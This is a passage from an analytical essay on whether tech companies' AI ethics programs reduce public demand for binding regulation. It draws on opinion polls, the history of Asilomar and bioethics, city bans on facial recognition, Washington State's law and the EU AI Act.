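In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to help campaigners mobilize the public, which they argue warnings of extinction have not done. Extinction would therefore be a poor subject for any company trying to distract voters.

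The result suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. If companies' ethics talk constantly focuses on biased facial recognition, people who hear it may well keep worrying about surveillance, just as readers of the existential headlines kept worrying about misinformation. That makes it harder to argue that a debate about bias causes the public to forget everything else.

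It provides less evidence about remedies. The headlines alarmed people without offering a solution, whereas a company's ethics program signals that someone is dealing with the problem. A person could worry equally about bias and surveillance and still accept a bias test as a sufficient response to both. The environmental experiments are closer to that situation.

Institutions may also be easier to distract than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a legislative committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction can't also use it to examine hiring software.

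### Government rules or company rules

Public demand for AI regulation is high, even if ethics talk has lowered it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Their average answer to whether AI requires regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody can say whether that figure would have been higher among a similar public that had never encountered company principles, because there is no such public to compare.

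Lundgren and Tallberg also used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of regulation people preferred. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals differed in up to three ways: whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

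For example, one proposal might promote safety, come from technology firms and apply nationally, while the other promotes innovation, comes from a government and applies internationally. Someone who picked the first might care about safety, trust companies or dislike international rules, and a single choice can't show which. Because a computer assigned the features at random, the other features balanced out over many pairs, so the researchers could work out how much each one mattered.

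Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation (about 56% of the time compared with 44%). These figures understate the preference because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people couldn't choose between aims. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

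The preference for government over technology firms was about a quarter as large, at roughly 3 points. By the same calculation, the government's proposal won about 53% of the pairs in which different bodies wrote the rules. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government. People in India and South Africa showed no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly toward technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private rules where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technology.

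The preference for government was also 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics people considered than on the first. It must therefore have been close to zero on the first topic, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In the workplace questions, people showed no clear preference between government and technology firms, so the supermarket chain that scores applicants by software might meet less resistance to industry-written rules than a police department would.

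This result may not show support for self-regulation, because respondents were asked who should develop a regulation and weren't told that companies could ignore or withdraw it, as they can with self-regulation. Americans were much less divided when the AI Policy Institute told them that companies would check their own compliance. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 62% preferred standards set and checked by government, while 24% preferred standards set and checked by companies (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents also preferred required review of advanced AI models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

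Many Americans also suspect the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults from the same month. In it, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Another 15% thought they did both equally, and 33% were unsure.

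These answers suggest that ethics talk has not lulled the public into trusting the industry. But people can distrust a company and still accept the remedy it proposes. In the same survey, 89% wanted companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before release. Microsoft requested something similar for facial recognition in 2018. Respondents may have thought independent review was a good idea, though, no matter who proposed it.

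The 89% figure also doesn't measure firm conviction. Respondents chose among four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and the published results show no middle position. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% chose the option of saying they didn't know enough.

### The data center question

The AI Policy Institute found less support for banning local data centers, which house the computers companies use to train and run AI, when respondents could choose standards instead. This seems to show a mild remedy displacing a strict one. The institute offered respondents two options at a time, and the exact wording matters.

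The description of the ban always read, "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community." The least restrictive option let companies build and run data centers there, with no additional rules for AI systems and users responsible for any illegal activity. The middle option also allowed the data centers but put "guardrails" on AI systems. It gave examples of what these "could include", from rules on safety, security and openness to retraining for workers and measures to prevent the most extreme dangers.

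| Options offered | Ban | Allow with no AI rules | Allow with guardrails | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no rules | 57% | 21% | Not offered | 22% |
| No rules or guardrails | Not offered | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| Ban or guardrails | 38% | Not offered | 47% | 15% |

The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. This suits its general position, since its report presents mandatory standards as the choice of a majority that wants neither a ban nor an unregulated industry. Its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates the result by saying that a data center with guardrails has majority support. Support was 47% when a ban was also an option.

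The release also says that majorities in both parties would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those majorities come from a question whose only other option was a data center without rules, so people who wanted no data center could not say so. When the institute offered a ban as the alternative to guardrails, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%.

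Support for a ban fell 19 points because another remedy was on offer, which is literally crowding out. Whether this is worrying depends on why people switched.

On one reading, the people who switched made a better-informed choice. A voter might like guardrails best, a ban second, and an unregulated data center least. She would pick the ban in the first question and guardrails in the last without changing her mind. If those who switched were like her, 57% was an overestimate of how many people wanted a ban, because some chose it only to avoid having no rules. The critics' argument would then apply in reverse, since leaving out the moderate option had narrowed the choice.

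Some evidence suggests that people can weigh such choices sensibly. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) showed 1,202 Americans arguments for and against government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, though the program concluded that the public was more wary of unregulated AI than of regulation. Respondents who see merit in both sides may have good reasons for preferring a compromise.

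On the other reading, a reassuring word distracted people from what they wanted. The guardrails would apply to AI systems, and the description included no protections against a data center's noise or its use of water and electricity, so anyone who opposed one for those reasons had as much reason to oppose it as before. The guardrails were also vague, since the rules "could include" several protections but none was required.

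The institute made voters choose between national rules for AI and no data center next door, but a voter can want both. The experiments on carbon taxes and nudges are stronger evidence of displacement because people could support both policies, yet they backed the tax less when a nudge was available.

The right reading depends partly on why people oppose data centers. Axios (2026) reported a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near one. Axios concluded that data centers had become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. If so, rules for AI systems address the real complaint, and people who switched were being reasonable. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed local data centers in June and July 2026, up 12 points from four months earlier, while their broader views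 of AI had hardly changed. That fits better with worries about the buildings themselves.

The order of the questions may also have contributed. The published results don't indicate that different people answered the three questions, although the institute says it used separate groups for some items. If everyone answered in the order shown, most would have chosen guardrails over no rules just before comparing guardrails with a ban, and might have wanted to be consistent.

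To separate the two readings, researchers could run another experiment and tell half of the respondents exactly what the guardrails would and wouldn't do before offering the choice, much as Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told people how little a nudge would achieve. If support for the ban recovered, many people had switched because they misunderstood the alternative. If it stayed at 38%, they probably preferred the guardrails.

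The institute found an even larger fall in support when it asked about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Yet 82% in the same poll agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is also a conditional ban. People tend to agree with the statements in surveys of this kind, so 82% is probably too high, but the 21% can't be a reliable count of people willing to stop companies from building something either.

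### Why a list of options can't measure imagination

Like the environmental experiments, the data center poll suggested a ban to people before asking whether they wanted one, so it can't show how many had already thought of it. In 1987 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported how much difference such suggestions can make. When Americans were asked to name the most important problem facing the country, fewer than 3% mentioned any of four problems that the researchers had chosen because people rarely brought them up. When the researchers listed those four and also let people name something else, 60% picked one from the list. Most people evidently took the list as a guide to what they were supposed to consider.

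AI polls have the same problem. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey in which people ticked every policy they would ask for. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax combined with a dividend. Probably few of them would have suggested it unprompted. The poll shows that many people like the idea when they see it, which is useful to a politician, but it doesn't show what they would have proposed.

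Polls can still test part of the claim that ethics talk narrows the rules people can imagine. If ethics talk had made a ban seem absurd, people would reject one even when a pollster suggested it. But majorities chose a ban over no rules for both data centers and more powerful AI. Americans in 2026 could evidently take a ban seriously, after about a decade of company ethics principles. The polls don't show whether they would have suggested one unprompted.

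FrameWorks came closest to answering this question, through 100 short interviews. Its researchers began with open questions about AI and its effects on society, then introduced different descriptions of the problem. After hearing that AI amplifies society's biases, participants talked about more government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy lessons and notices on AI that uses biased information. Descriptions that stressed power led participants toward greater transparency about data and stronger regulation of the industry.

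All of these remedies would leave AI in use, as the critics would expect. But FrameWorks lists examples of the answers without counting them, so it isn't clear whether anyone suggested a ban. Some of the messages about power also urged people to hold companies accountable, which may have led them to suggest that remedy.

With a larger sample, open questions would also show the order in which people think of remedies. If people who had read a company's principles mentioned bias tests first and a ban third, the principles would have changed what came to mind first without making a ban unthinkable. If they never mentioned a ban but readily supported one when an interviewer brought it up, they would have left it out because they hadn't thought of it, not because they had rejected it.

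People type only a few words in reply to such questions and tend to repeat whatever was in the news that week, so leaving out a remedy doesn't prove that they couldn't have thought of it. Interviewers can help by asking "What else could anyone do?" until the person runs out of ideas. Two readers who don't know which message each person saw should then sort the answers separately, because a reply such as "stop them" could mean a ban, a fine or a warning letter.

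## An earlier case: genetics and bioethics

Historians and sociologists can follow a public debate for decades, which no experiment can do, and genetics has given them an unusually long record. In the 1960s, American scientists and theologians argued publicly about whether anyone should redesign human beings. Several scholars say the debate later narrowed to how to use genetic techniques safely and fairly. They attribute less of this change to companies than critics of technology companies might expect.

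### What Asilomar left off its agenda

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a possibly cancer-causing monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but dropped the idea after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Researchers did so, and in February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume.

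They focused on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. Their final statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and prescribed stricter precautions for each higher level, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, based its rules on that statement.

The Asilomar organizers kept other subjects out. In opening remarks quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), David Baltimore, one of the organizers, said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was "not designed to deal with that question". A working group had asked the conference to call for a treaty against building modified microbes for military use. Baltimore told the participants that the organizers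 had deliberately left this out of their draft because some people there saw it as a philosophical question about free inquiry.

Human genetic engineering was off the agenda too. Shortly before the conference, a citizen in Wisconsin wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might soon produce human life by cloning or in artificial wombs. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, found Berg's handwritten answer: "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference later this month."

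J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biology, thinks these choices mattered more than the safety rules. His *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves, which may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually produces distrust. *CRISPR Democracy*, which he wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology, had already set out the steps of the argument. Scientists first reduce the question to the risks they know best. Everyone else must then defer to them as the experts on those risks. People who raise larger questions seem not to understand the science, so safety becomes the only question that the public can properly ask about.

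Genetically modified crops are their main example. The conference participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt they couldn't reliably assess the risks. They also ignored patents and the effects on farmers. Protesters around the world later fought over all three issues.

Two of the organizers, Berg and Singer (1995), answered the criticism in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They say they left ethics out on purpose because time was short, public health was more urgent, and engineering plants, animals and people was still too speculative to discuss usefully. After twenty years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technique.

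This is a good reason to discuss safety first, but it doesn't explain why biologists should have been the ones to decide. Alexander Capron, one of a few lawyers at Asilomar, told them that weighing risks against benefits "is a social decision". In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), another non-scientist recalled being given the narrower task of warning the scientists how severely society would punish them if a microbe escaped and caused harm. Berg and Singer also count it as a success that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation, which doesn't dispel the suspicion that this was the purpose.

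### Did safety become the only question?

Public debate continued after the Asilomar conference. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory, halted experiments for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and a community activist. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One of them, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have let a commission made up mostly of non-scientists license laboratories. Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

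Most of this argument was still about safety. The mayor of Cambridge warned of incurable diseases and monsters, and the city eventually made the NIH guidelines binding locally. A few people asked the larger question. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, said on television in 1977 that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place", and protesters took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum, chanting "We shall not be cloned".

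Brandt's history supports part of Hurlbut's argument. She finds that Americans had debated cloning and the control of human heredity throughout the 1960s, and that Asilomar narrowed this debate while starting a new one about laboratory hazards. Scientists themselves had encouraged the earlier debate. In 1959 the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller suggested that society would gain from producing many genetic copies of people as able as Einstein or Lincoln. When members of the public repeated such scenarios as warnings in the 1970s, molecular biologists accused them of confusing science with science fiction.

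But the debate did not narrow in the same way in West Germany. German officials and scientists also negotiated laboratory safety rules in the late 1970s, mostly out of public view. After the first child conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in Britain in 1978, Germans began to argue about recombinant DNA, embryo research and cloning together. Churches, trade unions and feminist groups joined in, and the memory of Nazi eugenics was present throughout the debate.

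The German debate was broader than the American one, so an expert agenda alone cannot determine what people imagine. The comparison suggests that an agenda has more influence where no strong movement or national memory keeps people asking other questions. It also fits Jasanoff's view that people in different countries imagine different futures for the same technology.

When one forum leaves out a question, people can also take it up in another. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking the treaty by then, but governments had adopted the prohibition that the Asilomar conference had declined to discuss.

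### Evans on the thinning of the debate

The sociologist John H. Evans made the most systematic attempt to explain the change. *Playing God?* (Evans 2002) covers American writing on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995. Evans sampled books and articles, recorded whom they cited, and treated the most-cited authors as the influential ones. He also looked at which authors were often cited together, which shows who belonged to the same conversation.

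Evans divided the years into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications and repeated the analysis for each. A theologian who was central in one period might hardly appear in the next. Evans then read the influential texts to see what kind of argument their writers used. Counting citations first made it harder to pick only authors who suited the theory. But citations show which authors other writers noticed, not necessarily which ones the public listened to, and writers also cite authors to attack them.

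The main finding is that debate moved from "thick" to "thin". In a thick debate, people argue about goals and methods together, asking whether a technique is consistent with their ultimate values. A thin debate takes the goals as settled. Suppose doctors could alter an embryo's genes to make the child taller. A thin debate would cover whether the procedure is safe, whether the parents understood it and whether poor families could get it too. A thick debate would also cover whether parents should choose their children's height at all.

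In a 2003 review of the book, Ritola gives "What ends should science serve?" as an example of a question that dropped out of the debate. Theologians had pressed it in the 1960s. By the 1980s, according to Evans, the debate was mostly about which techniques best served four goals that nobody had to defend anymore: respecting people's choices, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly.

Evans argues that the thinning of the debate was not inevitable, because particular professions brought it about while competing for authority. He rejects two familiar explanations. One is that the debate became thinner as it became more democratic. The other, from the sociologist Max Weber, is that modern societies gradually replace arguments about ultimate values with calculation.

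The competition began when scientists such as Muller told the public what human beings ought to become. Theologians regarded that as their subject, and their objections alarmed the public. Legislators began to consider limits on genetic research, which threatened the scientists' control of their own work. Scientists responded by narrowing their stated aim to relieving suffering, which hardly anyone opposes, and by lobbying for government advisory commissions in place of laws.

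Unelected commissioners can't easily tell a divided country which ultimate values to hold, but they can apply a short list of principles that most people accept. The commissions needed advisers who could supply such principles, and the new profession of bioethics grew to meet that need. Evans treats the work of a presidential commission in the early 1980s as the point at which thin argument became dominant.

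The scientists behaved much as critics say technology companies do, avoiding binding law by supporting milder oversight. But they were mostly protecting their authority and freedom to do research, and they didn't need to pay anyone to make thin arguments because the commissions rewarded such arguments with influence.

### Objections to Evans

In *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe (2003) admires the book but thinks it exaggerates. He objects that Evans excludes from bioethics anyone who argues about ultimate values. That rules out Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of the field, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush had appointed to lead a national bioethics council. Bioethics will look thin if its definition leaves out everyone who argues about ultimate values. Critics of technology companies make the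 same mistake when they count only tame work as "ethical AI".

Wolpe also doubts that commissions introduced thin argument, because their language resembles older codes of research ethics and includes plenty about human dignity. He adds that bioethicists discuss life's ultimate purposes almost endlessly in journals and on the radio. Perhaps government commissions in a liberal democracy should leave such questions to newspapers, pulpits and conversations at work.

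The last point is the most serious because it accepts much of what Evans observed but denies that it is a problem. A country with many religions has good reason not to let an appointed panel decide what human life is for. But this defense works only if those other conversations can influence the law, and Evans's complaint is that the commissions took over advising legislators. Kass's council provides evidence for both sides. It spent much of its time on whether people should use biotechnology to improve themselves, which shows that a government body can hold a thick debate, but it did so only after a president chose a chairman who wanted one.

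Ritola's criticism is philosophical. Evans tends to link thick debate with the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, and thin debate with judging acts by their consequences. But people who judge by consequences can also argue about which consequences are worth having. And some thick language is too vague to settle anything. "Playing God" could mean any human interference with nature, including farming, or it could mean only miracles. A committee that drops the phrase may be thinking more clearly, even though its debate has become thinner by Evans's measure.

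### The Human Genome Project's ethics program

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, announced that the project to map all human genes would spend part of its budget studying its own effects on society. The program became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) records that the program received 3% of NIH's genome budget at first and 5% from 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. By 2020 the program's grants had grown to about $22 million a year.

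Critics have drawn much of their material from Watson's own remarks. "It kept us from being attacked," he said of the program, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who later led the program's working group, recalled him saying at a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking.

The more important charge is that the program could study the project's consequences but not question the project. Bioethicists worried from the start that grants would direct their colleagues "downstream", to what people might do with genetic information. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarizes a similar complaint by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that the program did too little to steer the research and that its place inside the project prevented truly independent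 criticism.

The list of topics eligible for grants in 1990 partly supports this. It includes insurance, privacy and genetic counseling, all of which assume that the mapping will go ahead. But it also includes the history of eugenics, the ownership of genetic discoveries, and what counts as health or disease. A scholar could use such a grant to ask a thick question, but few seem to have done so. A review in 2000 found very few philosophical, theological or economic studies among the projects.

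In 1996, a dispute showed the limits of the working group's independence. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on the genetics of behavior. Andrews resigned, complaining of interference with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy needed limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, asked why the money should be split 95 to 5 and suggested 50 to 50. The remaining members resigned after an outside evaluation, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

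Defenders reply that the program helped change the law. Dolan and colleagues say it contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American employers and health insurers may use genetic information. Its research also informed a government report used as evidence in a Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, a testing company. In 2013 the court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene, which ended a common and profitable practice.

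Dolan and colleagues work in this field, and one of their centers receives money from the genome institute. They also can't show that Congress or the court would have decided differently without the research. Even so, the examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that official ethics talk reduces the demand for binding law. The examples do fit the "downstream" charge well, since both decisions limit what companies can do with genetic knowledge but not the research that produced it.

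### The rules against editing future generations

The law on human genetics contains a strict prohibition, though we would expect it to contain few prohibitions if thinning had removed them from the debate. Doctors may treat a patient by altering ordinary body cells, but many countries forbid them to alter the germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos, because the patient's descendants would inherit the change. Germany made this a crime in 1990, and a 1997 European convention on biomedicine forbids it in ratifying countries. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

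American restrictions are less direct. In April 2015 Collins, by then director of NIH, said the agency would not fund gene editing in human embryos (Arizona State University, 2023). No statute requires the agency to refuse. Later that year Congress used a spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryos with heritable changes, and it has renewed the measure repeatedly.

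Elected politicians don't have to accept the thin reasoning of an expert panel. In 1994 a panel advising the NIH concluded that scientists could ethically create embryos for some kinds of research. President Bill Clinton announced within hours that he disagreed.

Thin reasoning can also support a prohibition, without a theory of what human beings should become. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists opposed even attempting germline changes unless the medical benefit was indisputable and safety was complete. In 2015, Berg and Baltimore were among those who called for a moratorium on such changes.

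Better technology can remove the reason for a prohibition based on safety. Someone who objected only to the danger will stop objecting once the procedure is safe, but someone who objects to designing descendants will not. Thinning may therefore have left the ban in place while weakening the case for keeping it. The title of a 2021 article by Evans refers to "the Fall of the Somatic/Germline Barrier", which suggests that he no longer considers the old dividing line secure.

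### Company money in bioethics

Drug companies did eventually pay for bioethics. Elliott (2001), in *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, lists some of the gifts. Pfizer, Monsanto and at least seven other companies supported the University of Pennsylvania's bioethics center. SmithKline Beecham gave $1 million to fund a genetics program at Stanford's center. A foundation belonging to the drug company Aventis gave $587,870 to a center in the Midwest for the Research Integrity Project.

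In 2000 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a special issue of its journal on the antidepressant Prozac, with an article by the bioethicist Carl Elliott and a harsher one by the psychiatrist David Healy. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the center's largest from any company, citing the issue.

Both sides can use this story. The editors published the articles anyway, so the money had not stopped them. But the next editor to consider such an issue would know that publishing it could mean losing funding. A Toronto clinic that had received $1.5 million from Lilly later withdrew a job offer to Healy, after he mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide in a lecture. The clinic denied that Lilly had anything to do with it, and Elliott concedes that outsiders can't know.

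Some bioethicists thought the danger could be managed. Thomas Donaldson, who directed an ethics program at a business school, compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who are paid by their clients but need a reputation for honesty. Elliott answers that other accountants can check an audit, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed her mind because of an argument or a fee. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics* accuses Elliott of trying to cause a scandal. It cites a Pfizer-funded article that criticized drug companies' gifts to doctors, and it argues that politicians threatened bioethics more than industry did.

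Evans places the decisive thinning of the debate between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, while most of the gifts that Elliott describes date from around 2000. Those later gifts can't have caused the change, but they could have helped preserve it, since companies have good reason to support a profession that already takes the goals of research as given.

In an early summary of the project, Evans attributed the decline of religious and other thick arguments to the state replacing voluntary organizations as the source of bioethics' funding and legitimacy. The genome program's money was also public, but it came from the agency whose project the scholars were supposed to examine. Replacing company grants with government ones, as Metzinger and others have proposed, would therefore not be enough to widen a debate. The scholars would also need a funder with no stake in the answer and an audience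 that wanted more than usable principles.

Companies may still have narrowed the debate in other fields. University scientists developed recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded the year after Asilomar. A company that already sells the technology under discussion has more to lose from a thick debate. Lilly, for example, stopped its gift to the Hastings Center over a single issue of a journal.

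## Which laws were passed after the ethics phase

After 2018, legislators passed quite a number of restrictive rules, first on facial recognition in American cities and then on several uses of AI in Europe. That would not be expected if company ethics talk hid such rules from view. But nobody can observe which laws would have passed if companies had never published a principle or funded an institute. There might have been more bans, but there might also have been fewer, since some campaigners took their evidence from ethics research. The record does show who proposed each rule, what reasons they gave and who fought it.

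### The city bans

In May 2019 San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, near Boston, did the same in June, and Oakland in July. By the end of March 2020 at least seven American cities had blocked government use, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. Boston joined them that June. In September Portland, Oregon, banned government use and also stopped private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels.

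Local politicians proposed these bans, usually with civil liberties groups. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned since 2016 for laws requiring police to get approval from elected officials before buying surveillance equipment. San Francisco's ban was one clause in such an ordinance, sponsored by city supervisor Aaron Peskin. The campaigners spoke of civil rights, racial justice and government surveillance, terms in use long before companies published AI principles.

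Campaigners also relied on research into bias. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but the worst was wrong about darker-skinned women 35% of the time. Campaigners often cited the study, and Boston's councillors gave such errors as a reason for their ban. A study from the Media Lab and a company laboratory therefore helped to get the software banned, whereas critics of company ethics expect research on bias to lead to better software. This is good evidence for Bietti's side of the argument.

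A ban that rests on error rates may not last, though. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, told the council he didn't want the technology until it was 100% accurate, which implies he might want it then. San Francisco's supervisors also objected to continuous government monitoring, which accurate software makes worse.

### Washington State and Microsoft

Washington, Microsoft's home state, chose a milder rule. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6280 on March 12, 2020, after a House vote of 63 to 33 (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report ESSB 6280*, 2020). The sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a Microsoft employee, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law*.

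Washington State's facial recognition law applies to state and local agencies. According to Hunton's *Washington State passes law restricting use of facial recognition services*, an agency that wants to use the technology must give notice, specify the purpose and produce an "accountability report" on the service and its data. Suppliers must let independent testers check their software for accuracy and bias. Police need a warrant to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance, except in an emergency. The Washington Senate Democrats' press release *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) overstates the law by saying that it "prohibits" such surveillance.

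Microsoft had proposed most of these provisions in December 2018, including the independent tests and the requirement for a court order except in emergencies. Its president, Brad Smith, praised the law for accelerating "market forces to address the risk of bias". The law is a clear case of a company getting roughly the moderate regulation it had asked for.

The ACLU of Washington supported two stricter bills before the legislature, which would have halted the use of facial recognition while the communities most affected decided whether anyone should use it. It opposed SB 6280 for threatening to "legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of the technology, and noted that Microsoft had strongly supported the bill's first version. When the governor signed the law, the ACLU repeated that people should decide "if it should be used at all" as well as how.

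This may be the best example of crowding out in the history of facial recognition law, because legislators who felt they had to do something could vote for SB 6280 instead of a moratorium. It is a poor example of weakened imagination, since one of the moratorium bills had been before the legislature for two years in a row. The moratorium might also have failed anyway. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs opposed even SB 6280, presumably because they thought it too strict, and would have opposed a moratorium much more strongly.

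The effect of company ethics language is hard to separate here from the effect of ordinary lobbying. Nguyen spoke of the technology's "moral implications" and Smith spoke of bias, but Microsoft also had money, local jobs and an employee in the Senate. It might have got the same law without publishing any principles.

Demand for a ban also continued after the state law passed. In June 2021 the council of King County, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, voted unanimously to stop county departments, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition.

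### Company pauses and later loosening

For a while in 2020, companies' own limits on police use of facial recognition were stricter than those in Washington State's law. IBM withdrew from the business that June. Within days, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a national law. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely.

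Boston's council passed its ban two weeks after Amazon announced its pause, and Portland's passed its own within three months. The bans are evidence against the idea that self-regulation lowers demand for law, since these pauses were specific and credible, unlike most ethics principles, and so should have had that effect. In Congress, a group of Democrats introduced a bill to halt federal use of facial recognition in the month of Amazon's announcement, but it never reached a vote. Amazon had said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress didn't, but it is hard to blame the pause for that, since Congress had written no such rules before it.

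The pauses did not stop specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI from selling facial recognition to the police. The companies that had paused could also reinterpret their promises. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to build the British government a biometrics system that included face matching, and maintained that this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. Google went further in February 2025, when it deleted from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons.

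Some legislators also loosened their bans. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. In 2022, Virginia replaced its rule that local police get the legislature's permission before using the technology with a set of conditions. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches that their own cities forbade.

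Worry about violent crime and pressure from the police explain most of these reversals. The politicians who changed their minds mostly talked about murders, though a critic could say that years of company talk about fairness had made the software look more acceptable.

In 2026 the rules are still a patchwork of city bans and state conditions, and some places have no specific rule. Congress has never passed a national limit on police use. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* (Stewart, Mullins and Greitens, 2025) describes how the White House asked for comments on biometric technology in 2021 and received 130 responses. The comments helped shape a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and then President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025.

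### The European prohibitions

European officials considered banning facial recognition early on but dropped the idea. A draft of the European Commission's White Paper on AI, leaked in January 2020, raised the possibility of banning the technology in public places for three to five years. The version published a month later left that option out.

Restrictive rules came back in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act with a short list of prohibited practices. The European Parliament, which had to agree on the law with the member states' governments, asked for a much longer list in June 2023.

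| Use of AI | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Identifying faces in recorded footage | Allowed on conditions | Banned, unless a judge approves it for a serious crime | Allowed on conditions |
| Recognizing people's emotions | Allowed on conditions | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
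| Predicting who will commit a crime | Allowed on conditions | Banned | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build databases | No specific rule | Banned | Banned |

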